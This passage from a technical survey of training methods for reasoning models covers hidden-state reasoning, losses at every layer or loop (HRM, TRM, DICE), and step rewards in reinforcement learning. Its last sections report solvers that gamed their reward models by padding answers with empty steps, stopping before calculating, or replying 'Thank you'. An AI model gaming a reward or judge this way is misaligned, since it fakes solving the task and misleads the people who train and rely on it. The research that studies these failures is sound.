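Fan and colleagues suggest that reading late gives the early blocks time to improve, and that a decoder benefits from reading early because it lengthens the gradient's path. Timing changes the results by less than two points either way, and the two best versions each had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three runs, so this is weak evidence about when to read.

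The choice of readout matters more in small models. GPT-2 scored 44.1% with direct readout and 35.5% with the decoder. Direct readout therefore looks safer, and it doesn't require training a second language model.

Without any step loss on the blocks, the 3-billion-parameter model still reached 63.3%, compared with 38.3% for a model trained only on answers with no hidden steps. Fan and colleagues introduced the blocks in stages, replacing one written step at a time, as Coconut does. Most of the improvement came from the loops, the extra positions and the staged training, and the step loss added 6.7 points. Making the states retain their own steps was also useful but secondary in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

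The step loss also can't make up for too little computation. A model trained with the same step targets but only two passes scored 14.6%. A model with six passes but only one position per step instead of 25 scored 49.7%, because a single hidden state had to represent a whole equation.

Training on fixed step targets could limit a model to one solution per question, but LOTUS still represented parts of some alternatives. Fan and colleagues examined 341 training questions that had a second valid solution absent from the training data. Of the numbers that appeared only in the second solution, 64% were among the model's five most likely tokens at some position in the blocks.

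### How far hidden steps still trail written ones

On GSM8K, reasoning in hidden states now scores nearly as well as written steps for models of up to 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, LOTUS scores 70.0%, or 70.6% with CODI's loss added, compared with 71.5% for written steps. CODI with SIM-CoT was 9.2 points behind. LOTUS scores 1.1 points lower than written steps at 1 billion parameters and 1.4 points higher on GPT-2. When the training solutions are full sentences instead of bare equations, the scores at 3 billion are 68.1% and 68.4%.

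Fan and colleagues did not test an 8-billion-parameter model. At that size, CODI with SIM-CoT is 7.6 points behind written reasoning steps, although *SIM-CoT* mentions closing the gap in its abstract.

At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS's hidden steps average 63.9% on three other sets of arithmetic problems that the models had not trained on, compared with 62.1% for written steps. Its reasoning is also faster, taking 133 milliseconds per problem compared with 339 for written steps. When the written steps are full sentences, LOTUS takes 141 milliseconds compared with 964.

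Written steps are a weak baseline in these tests, however. The written solutions for GSM8K average only about 28 tokens, whereas current reasoning models often write thousands. The score for written steps also hardly rises between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that something other than the model's ability limits it, perhaps the training data. And 99% of the problems need no more than six steps, the number of blocks in LOTUS. For longer problems, LOTUS writes the remaining steps as text.

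## Losses at every layer or pass of a network

Deep supervision, a loss at several layers or passes, usually needs no reasoning steps at all. Every readout has the final answer as its target:

loss = −Σ over depths k of w_k × log p_k(answer | question)

Here p_k(answer | question) is the probability that the readout at depth k assigns to the correct answer, and w_k is the weight of that depth. The term for the last depth is the main loss, and the other terms are early-answer losses.

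One reason to add these terms is that the gradient of the main loss has to travel back through every layer. If each layer shrinks it by 10%, a layer 50 layers below the output receives about 0.5% of it, whereas a readout attached to that layer supplies a gradient directly. The other reason is that usable early answers let a network stop sooner on easy problems, as Han and colleagues' image model does.

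### Image networks and decay schedules

Lee, Xie and colleagues named the method in *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2014). They attached a classifier to each hidden layer of an image-recognition network, arguing that features good enough to classify the image directly would also help the layers above. Each extra loss stopped counting once it fell below a threshold. In the same year, Google's first Inception network had two auxiliary classifiers in its middle layers, whose losses were each weighted by 0.3, to increase the gradient reaching the layers below.

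The Inception designers later doubted that explanation. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), Szegedy and colleagues reported that the auxiliary classifiers made no difference early in training, when weak gradients should matter most. The classifiers raised accuracy slightly near the end of training, and removing the lower one did no harm. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers mainly acted as regularisers, keeping the network from fitting accidental details of the training pictures.

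Al-Rfou and colleagues removed the extra losses of their 64-layer text model on a fixed schedule. The loss at layer l ended after l/128 of the training, so layer 16's loss ended after an eighth of it and layer 32's after a quarter. A schedule like this suits early-answer losses because the lower layers can't predict as well as the whole network.

But a developer who wants early answers in use can't switch their losses off. Le and colleagues report an experiment on this by Bae and colleagues, who turned Google's Gemma language model into a two-loop model. They kept the weight of the final loss at 1 and varied the weight of the loss after the first loop:

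| Weight of the first loss | Accuracy after loop 1 | Accuracy after loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

The early answer improved by 6.4 points, while the final answer changed by at most 0.4, too little to be a clear gain or loss. This suggests that early answers in a two-loop language model can improve with almost no effect on the final answer, though puzzles that take many passes are a harder test.

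### A loss after every segment

In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by refining a hidden state. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million parameters on most tasks. Both use deep supervision in an unusual form. For a Sudoku, training goes as follows:

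1. The network starts from a standard hidden state, reads the puzzle, and runs a block of computation called a segment. It then predicts the whole completed grid.
2. The loss compares this grid with the solution, and training updates the parameters at once.
3. The hidden state goes on to the next segment as plain numbers, with no gradient attached.
4. The next segment starts from that state and gets the same target. This repeats up to 16 times.

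In symbols, with sg ("stop gradient") marking numbers that the gradient treats as constants:

z_i = F(sg(z_{i−1}), puzzle), loss_i = −log p(solution | z_i)

HRM has an extra readout that learns to predict whether the current grid is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle when the prediction is yes. HRM averages fewer than two segments per Sudoku during training but runs all 16 at inference.

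Cutting the gradient between segments reduces the computation needed for training. With an update after every segment, sending each gradient back to the start would take 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 backward passes through a segment instead of 16. However, the cut also prevents credit assignment across segments, because each segment is trained only on the grid it produces. If the third segment rules out a digit and this lets the fifth complete the grid, the fifth segment's loss sends no gradient back to the third.

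HRM also limits the gradient within each segment, which applies its networks six times but backpropagates through only the last two applications. Sapient justified this with a theorem about fixed points, which are states that another application would leave unchanged. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that the theorem doesn't apply because the hidden state is still changing at that stage. TRM instead runs two rounds without a gradient to improve the state, then backpropagates through all seven applications in the third round. This raised accuracy on difficult Sudokus from 56.5% to 87.4%, with the same loss after every segment.

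TRM also splits its hidden state into a current answer, which the readout uses, and a working state, which it doesn't use. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. The proposed reason is that a single state has to store both the current solution and the reasoning that led to it. An early-answer loss may therefore do less damage when the readout uses only part of the state.

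The main results come from four sets of puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles, and Maze-Hard has mazes of 30 by 30 squares. In the ARC-AGI tasks, the solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, 27 million parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
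| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

(The 87.4% on Sudoku belongs to a TRM without attention, which scored 0% on the mazes.)

### What explains the scores

In 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tasks, tested which parts of HRM accounted for its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the two-level design HRM is named for contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points. The number of segments in training mattered far more. Going from one to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

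Jolicoeur-Martineau cites this analysis as showing that deep supervision, which took accuracy from 19% to 39%, was the primary driver. The analysis doesn't establish that, because ARC Prize varied the number of segments, which changes the amount of computation as well as the number of losses. Separating the two effects would require a run with many segments and a single loss at the end.

In another ARC Prize comparison, a model trained with up to 16 segments but using only one to answer scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Both models do the same computation when answering, so the gain must come from training. It could come from the extra losses or from practice on half-finished grids.

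*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) compares training the same puzzle solver with a loss on all 16 of its internal iterations and with a loss on only the last one. Accuracy was 99.93% with all the losses and 99.72% with one. Because both accuracies are close to 100%, the other figures are more informative. With all the losses, the solver needed 3.9 network calls per solved puzzle and gave no wrong answers in 12,288 puzzles, compared with 6.2 calls and 16 wrong answers with one loss. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also reports that deep supervision appears to be a main driver of its results on Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1. The extra losses therefore probably help on such puzzles, though nobody has measured how much of HRM's score they explain.

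Much of the ARC-AGI score has other causes. When HRM answers, it receives a code number for the task instead of the task's examples, so it must have learned from those examples, during training, what the number stands for. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples of the 400 tasks in the test, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on other tasks. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM scores zero if the code number is blank or random, and that voting over 1,000 attempts adds 10.75 points to its score.

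Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM behaves from one segment to the next on Sudoku-Extreme. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as it would if each segment refined the grid a little. On a single puzzle, usually either the error stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once, or the hidden state settles on a wrong grid. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing and that each segment is another attempt.

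They also found that HRM can fail on easy puzzles. Given Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing, it reached and kept a correct grid only about 75% of the time, and sometimes never filled in any empty cell correctly. They attribute this to the training method. Every segment is trained to output the full solution and gets no gradient from later segments, so each learns to solve an extremely hard puzzle in one go. Segments rarely start from a nearly complete grid until late in training. Adding partly filled copies of the training puzzles fixed these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Combining this with many more attempts, which used varied inputs and several trained versions of the model, raised accuracy to 96.9%.

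A sudden jump isn't necessarily a guess, since people also get stuck on a Sudoku until one digit lets them fill in the rest. The large gain from extra attempts better supports Ren and Liu's view, and it makes the segments harder to describe as steps of reasoning.

TRM can lose correct answers too. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) ran the version with attention for longer than usual on Sudoku-Extreme. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% by 1,872 layers. A loss after every segment therefore doesn't guarantee that a network keeps a solution it has found.

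### Opposite results in 2026

Two papers tested losses at every pass against a single loss at the end and came to opposite conclusions.

Truong, Chang and colleagues argue in *Designing Training Objectives for Iterative Reasoning Agents* that using only a final loss causes two problems. The gradients that reach the early passes are noisy in size and unreliable in direction. The network also learns a routine for a fixed number of passes, which fails when it runs for more, because nothing constrains the intermediate states. Their method, DICE, attaches the same readout to every pass and adds a loss at each one, so that the readout can turn any intermediate state into a valid answer.

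DICE reportedly gave consistent gains across three kinds of iterative network. On prefix sums (the running totals of a sequence), it gave near-perfect results on problems beyond the training range. On mazes, it raised the share of completely correct solutions by 7.4 percentage points. The network also ran 6.6 times faster because it could stop once it had an answer.

Hung-Hsuan Chen (2026), who was not involved in the GPT-2 experiments described in the last section, found the reverse in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*. The task is to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a path from node s to node r. Chen's looped transformer lets each node attend only to itself and its direct neighbours, so information moves at most one link per pass. On the chain s → a → b → c → r, the state of r can't reflect s until the fourth pass. The readout uses only the final states of s and r, so detecting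 a path of N links, or hops, takes at least N passes.

Chen trained on paths of 1 to 5 hops and tested on paths of up to 12. The loss blends the two objectives, with T as the number of passes:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss after pass T) + α × (average of the losses after passes 1 to T)

At α = 0 the network trains on its final answer alone, which Chen calls silent thinking. At α = 1 every pass counts equally. These are averages over five runs:

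| α | 10-hop paths, with enough passes | 12-hop paths, after one pass | Training accuracy, average over passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 51% | 65.4% | 96.9% |

Half of the answers are yes, so chance accuracy is 50%. At α = 0.1 with eight passes, each of the first seven passes has a weight of only 0.0125, while the last has 0.9125. Even these small weights on the early passes reduced 10-hop accuracy to chance in every run.

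The middle column is Chen's main evidence for the cause. After a single pass, s and r have information only about their immediate neighbours, so no network can determine whether a 12-hop path joins them. Without other clues, a network would score 50%. The networks with early losses scored 65% to 69%, which is possible only by using a statistical clue, such as how many links the graph has or how many leave s. Chen's explanation is that an early loss penalises the network for not yet having an answer, and using such a clue lowers the loss immediately. The network then uses its capacity for the clue and never develops the slower procedure that works for long paths. Chen calls this "bandwidth occupation".

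The one-pass accuracy shows that the network took a shortcut, but not that the shortcut caused the failure on long paths, since the early losses could have caused both separately. Chen's supporting evidence comes from networks of different widths (the number of values in each hidden state). With α = 1, the early answers improved as the width rose from 128 to 256 and 384, but the average score on paths longer than those in training stayed at 75%. With a final loss only, that average rose from 75% to 84% and then 87%.

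The early losses also did only limited harm. At a width of 128, networks trained with either loss got no further than 8 hops, so the early losses did no harm there. At 256, the average accuracy over paths of 6, 8, 10 and 12 hops was 75.0% with α = 0.1. Since the 10-hop and 12-hop paths contribute only chance accuracy, the network must still have been right on nearly all paths of 6 and 8 hops. The early losses prevented a further gain from the extra width. Chen ran this comparison only on the graph task, not on the two text-like tasks in the same paper.

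### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Several differences between the experiments could account for the opposite results. All of the explanations below are conjecture.

The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differ in what a network gains from an early guess. The prefix-sum task usually uses random bits and keeps only whether each total is odd or even, so its targets are running parities. As the parity results showed, no rule that ignores some of the relevant bits beats chance, so a network can lower its early losses only by computing more of the totals sooner. The task also has many outputs, and the first few may be right after one pass. An early loss rewards this partial progress, much as a step target would. Mazes and Sudokus also have many squares to get right. Reachability has a single yes-or-no answer, so there is no partial progress to reward, and Chen's graphs evidently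 contained clues that a shortcut could use.

One could test this by building graphs in which reachable and unreachable pairs have the same number of links overall and around each node. If early losses still did harm on these graphs, the shortcut couldn't be the reason.

The two groups may also have started from different baselines. Truong and colleagues argue that the final loss teaches a routine with a fixed number of passes. Chen trained with a random number of passes, between five and eight, so the final loss was applied at different depths. The network with α = 0 may already have had much of DICE's benefit.

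In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how large that benefit can be. They trained a looped transformer to track a simple machine whose state changes with every input symbol, using about one loop per symbol. When the loss was always computed on the last symbol after the last loop, the network was right on every 32-symbol test after loop 32, but its accuracy fell to 61% after loop 33 and 22% after loop 64.

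They then compared a fixed number of extra loops, four, with a number drawn at random from 0 to 8. Drawing the number at random raised accuracy at loop 64 from 30% to 86% but lowered it by 7 points at loop 36. In another version, the loss after the last loop was computed on one randomly chosen symbol instead of always on the last one, so the network also had to retain results from earlier loops. Its accuracy was still 99.8% at loop 64. None of these versions has a loss at intermediate loops, so a network can learn to retain its answers without one.

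Another difference is that Chen's network can't speed up, because the restriction on attention fixes how far information moves per pass. A network without that restriction could respond to early losses by finding a faster method, so the losses might improve the computation instead of encouraging a shortcut. The sorting network trained without hints, for example, found a way to settle most of its output in the first few steps.

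### What the readout leaves out

A hidden state can still need further computation after it yields a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues froze each symbol's hidden state at the loop where its answer first became correct, while the other positions continued. In a network that otherwise retained its answers well, accuracy on the last symbol fell from 100% to 4%. Freezing each position four loops later did no harm. Later positions evidently needed something that the state didn't yet contain when the readout first gave the right answer.

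Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, identify a quantity that a loss after every pass fails to control, and explain why. It is the size of the hidden state, meaning how large its numbers are overall. Many language models divide a hidden state by its size before reading it, a step called normalisation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Write the hidden state as H = s × u, where s is its size and u its direction. For H = (3, 4) the size is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8).
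2. The readout divides by s and uses only u. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) therefore give identical predictions and identical losses.
3. Since stretching H doesn't change the loss at that pass, the loss has no gradient along H. Training on it gives no direct push towards a larger or smaller size.
4. The loop itself does change the size. Each pass computes an update b from the direction u and adds it to the full state, so the next state is s × u + b.
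5. If the updates tend to point along u, the state grows by a similar amount on every pass, and the loss at each pass does nothing directly to stop it.
6. The larger the state, the less an update turns it. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns it by 11 degrees if its size is 5, but by about a thousandth of a degree if its size is 50,000.

The last step matters most for reasoning because the readout depends only on the state's direction. Once the state is large enough relative to the updates that change its direction, further passes barely affect the prediction. Losses at later passes depend indirectly on the state's size at earlier passes, but that signal weakens as the state grows.

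Sharma and Vu tested this on language models with 44 and 129 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text with four loops. Their remedy is a second auxiliary loss, a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared value in the hidden states. The table gives the norm of the final hidden state, which is its length as in the example, and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

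| Answer loss | Penalty | Norm, 44 million | Perplexity, 44 million | Norm, 129 million | Perplexity, 129 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last loop | No | 5,674 | 5.40 | 5,997 | 4.88 |
| After every loop | No | 39,207 | 6.04 | 56,051 | 5.35 |
| After the last loop | Yes | 21 | 5.28 | 27 | 4.81 |
| After every loop | Yes | 17 | 5.44 | 22 | 4.91 |

Without the penalty, adding a loss after every loop multiplied the growth by about seven to nine, though the norms varied widely between runs. The penalty reduced the norms to around 20. Reading the states without normalisation also limited the growth, with norms of 44 and 77, because the size of the states then affects the prediction and the loss can correct it.

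The growth made the extra loops useless. In a separate test of the smaller model trained with a loss after every loop, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. With the penalty, perplexity fell from 5.22 to 5.00 over the same loops. The unpenalised model can stop after one loop without losing anything, but only because the other three loops don't improve its predictions. A large speed-up from early stopping, such as the one reported for DICE, is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy at each depth.

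The growth also did not improve predictions. When Sharma and Vu reset every hidden state to its size after the first loop, the normalised models' cross-entropy rose by at most 0.0005. Even with the penalty, the models with a loss after every loop had slightly higher final perplexity than those with a single loss, 5.44 against 5.28 in the smaller model. Making early answers usable slightly worsened the final predictions here, as it may have done at the highest weight in Bae and colleagues' experiment.

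These models are small, and Sharma and Vu deliberately left out the normalisation that some looped models apply between passes. With it, the size can't build up from one pass to the next, so this failure may not occur.

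## Rewarding steps in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning replaces losses like these with a score for what the model wrote. For reasoning models, that score is usually a single reward for the whole solution, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Step rewards are meant to add the missing information about individual steps.

### One reward for the whole attempt

In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt's reward r becomes an advantage:

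advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt in proportion to this advantage. For example, if a model makes four attempts at (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 and only one reaches 29, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58. An attempt that writes 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 × 5 = 30 is therefore penalised as heavily for the correct 7 as for the incorrect 30.

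Over many attempts this partly corrects itself, because the 7 also appears in successful attempts and the 30 rarely does. But the averaging is slow, especially for longer solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, add that rewarding only the answer also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

If every attempt at a question fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters earned no reward on any attempt for 41.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 79.2% of those in a harder set. One epoch of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

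### How a process reward model works

A process reward model is usually a language model that reads the question and the solution so far, then gives the probability p that the latest step is right. It trains on solutions whose steps have labels y, 1 for good and 0 for bad:

loss = −Σ over steps k of [y_k × log p_k + (1 − y_k) × log(1 − p_k)]

An outcome reward model has the same architecture but learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer was right.

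Developers use step scores to select solutions and to train the solver. In selection, a fixed solver writes many solutions, and the process reward model picks one. Each solution needs a single score, usually the product or the minimum of its step scores. For example, steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give a product of 0.17 and a minimum of 0.2. In training, the step scores serve as rewards, and the solver's parameters change so that it writes more steps that score well.

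### Where the step labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is from people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used PRM800K, a dataset in which paid labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral for OpenAI. Its training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, since the model must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labellers, a similar selection strategy made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

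*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. After each step, a second model, the completer, continues the solution eight times, and a program checks the final answers. The share that are correct estimates the value of the solution so far. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step 2 but only 1 of 8 after step 3, the estimated value falls from 0.75 to 0.125, which suggests that the mistake is in step 3.

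Eight samples are enough to detect a drop of this size, but not a small one. The standard error of a value near 0.75 is about 0.15, so a change from 6 successes to 5 is weak evidence of a real drop. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained their reward model on a cruder label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. In the example, steps 2 and 3 would both get a 1, so the labels would no longer show the mistake. They chose this label because it works with ordinary training software for language models.

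Even a precise estimate does not measure whether a step is correct, because a strong completer can recover from an error and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations.

Implicit rewards avoid step labels altogether. The reward model is a language model that trains only on whether whole solutions were right, but its score has a special form:

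score of a solution = β × log [p(solution) / p_ref(solution)]

Here p is the reward model's probability, p_ref is that of a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. With β = 0.05, a token's term is 0.035 if its probability is 0.6 under the reward model and 0.3 under the reference, and −0.080 if those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposed using these terms as step scores, and found that adding Math-Shepherd's labels did not improve results further.

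Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that training under this approach constrains only the sum of the token terms, and many splits have the same sum. A two-step solution with a total of 1 could have step scores of 0 and 1, or of 4 and −3. The training data doesn't favour the split that penalises the faulty step. Their alternative trains the score of every partial solution to predict the final outcome, then scores each token by how much it changes a running total derived from the same model.

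The newest source is a judge that reasons before it scores. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026; not the Fan behind LOTUS) introduces this method as TIPS. The judge reads a solution, writes an analysis, labels every step, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and nobody checks the step labels. A judge that examines the steps carefully should predict the outcome correctly more often, so training should reinforce careful examination.

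Fan, Cong and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the information that the written analysis must contain about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis − uncertainty from the judge's error rate − uncertainty about the outcome once the steps are known

If the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty), the judge errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine the outcome (0 bits), the analysis contains at least 0.53 bits about the steps. An analysis can satisfy this bound by establishing only that there is an error somewhere, without locating it.

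The experiments are more convincing. ProcessBench is a test in which a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. These are average scores out of 100, where SCAN is a method that cleans up noisy labels from sampled continuations:

| Source of the labels | Base model | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.9 |
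| Sampled continuations (SCAN) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 |
| Implicit rewards | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41.5 |
| None: the untrained model reasons, then judges | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 |
| Outcomes only (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.7 |
| Outcomes only (TIPS) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.2 |

With the same base model, a judge trained on human ratings scored nearly twice as high as one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Among the newer judges, the untrained model already beat those trained on sampled or implicit labels, so part of TIPS's lead comes from reasoning before judging. TIPS training added 13.9 points when the judge wrote an analysis before giving its labels, but only 0.7 when it gave them without one.

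When TIPS used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the judge's predictions of the outcome kept improving, but its ability to find the faulty step peaked early and then declined, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, TIPS gained only 2.5 to 5.4 points, probably because failures on these tasks often come from something the model didn't do.

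### Selecting solutions is a different test from training the solver

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on word problems was by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, at DeepMind. They used GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. Besides wrong final answers, they had people count faulty reasoning among the solutions whose answers were right. In every row, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose one:

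| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
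| The same, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the well-known result. Both kinds of training led to about the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers reached more of its right answers by faulty reasoning. In that comparison, process supervision meant imitating human solutions, not rewarding steps. The last two rows compare the two reward models in reinforcement learning, where each model supplied the training signal and made the final choice, and they show no clear difference.

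Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. Their outcome reward model's predictions matched people's step labels more closely than the outcome labels it was trained on, apparently because training it to judge answers also trained it to detect bad steps. The reasoning error figures are rough because people rated only 200 solutions per model. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

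Lightman and colleagues then tested selection on the harder MATH problems, using reward models built from GPT-4. From 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%. Because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Process supervision again did better, at every amount of data. It also did better on recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% against 63.8% for outcome supervision.

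This result, first published in 2023, is often cited as evidence for training on step rewards. It isn't, because the solver never changed. Lightman and colleagues explicitly left reinforcement learning of the solver to later work. (They also favour process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, which is a separate argument from accuracy.)

Selection and training place different demands on a reward model. In selection, the candidates come from a solver that was never trained on the reward model's scores, so a flawed solution gets a high score only by chance. In training, every update moves the solver towards solutions that score highly, including those scored highly by mistake. After thousands of updates, the solver may write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

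Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added outcome or process reward models to a plain check of the final answer. Such models are good at selecting solutions, but neither kind improved training. The outcome reward model made almost no difference because it predicts whether the answer is correct, which the check already determines. The process reward model made the solver worse.

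That seems to contradict an early success reported in *Math-Shepherd*, where step rewards raised Mistral 7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% for an outcome reward model. But *Math-Shepherd* compared step rewards with a learned outcome model, not with a direct check of the answer, which is more accurate and takes almost no compute.

### Why adding up step rewards goes wrong

Reinforcement learning traditionally credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. For step t of a solution with n steps, the return is

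return(t) = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n

sometimes with later rewards discounted. The update raises the probability of steps whose return is above a baseline, such as the average over other attempts. In a game this makes sense, because points scored later are as real as points scored now. A proof doesn't get better by having more correct lines.

Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a solver on the sum of a judge's scores for its steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the solver wrote steps such as "Solve.", which the judge scored at 0.93, and later steps that consisted of an emoji or the word "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The rewards for this one solution added up to 146. Even a low score for an empty step increases the total, as long as it is above zero. At 0.13 per step, eight empty steps add up to more than a reward of 1 for the right answer.

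Allowing negative scores stops this but creates another problem. In the following example, the solver plans, restates the question and then multiplies wrongly:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Lowest from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Restate the question | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 7 × 5 = 30 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 30 − 6 = 24 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 (after the worst step) |

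If the step rewards are summed, this wrong solution earns 1.3, but the solver would have earned 1.8 by stopping after the second step, so it learns to plan without ever calculating. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation*. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% at the start. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't prevent the collapse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a more general reason, which is that summing also accumulates the judge's errors.

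### Taking the minimum, rewarding progress and gating

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, as in the last column of the table. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing. Extra steps can no longer raise the return, however well they score. In practice, they multiply each step's reward by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ over j of exp(−r_j / T)

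When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so ordinary software that sums rewards in effect computes the minimum.

Using the minimum stopped the early collapse but created the opposite loophole, because a solution with no steps has no bad step to lower its score. After 270 updates with process rewards alone, the solver began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The judge scores each step without seeing what follows, so it rated these answers highly as openings. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the judge alone. Checking the final answers of one problem in ten was enough to prevent it.

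Gao, Xu and colleagues had proposed two other limits in 2024. One subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets -0.7, so extra steps can't raise the total. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel and repetition adds nothing. Both made training stable. But a limit of this kind can also favour short solutions too much, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models exploit the models that score them both by writing many unnecessary steps and by writing hardly any.

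*Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines a step's reward as the change the step makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer. The bad step 3 in the sampling example would have a reward of 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625. An empty step doesn't change the chance, so its reward is 0. The rewards for a whole solution add up to the final chance minus the initial chance, regardless of the number of steps.

The paper argues that a model other than the solver, called the prover, should supply these chances. The choice of prover matters because one that always succeeds, even after a blunder, would show no change at any step, and neither would one that always fails. The method made searching among solutions 1.5 to 5 times more efficient than an outcome reward model did. It still needs a judge, though, because a second model has to predict the chances, and a solver can learn to exploit that model's mistakes as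 well.

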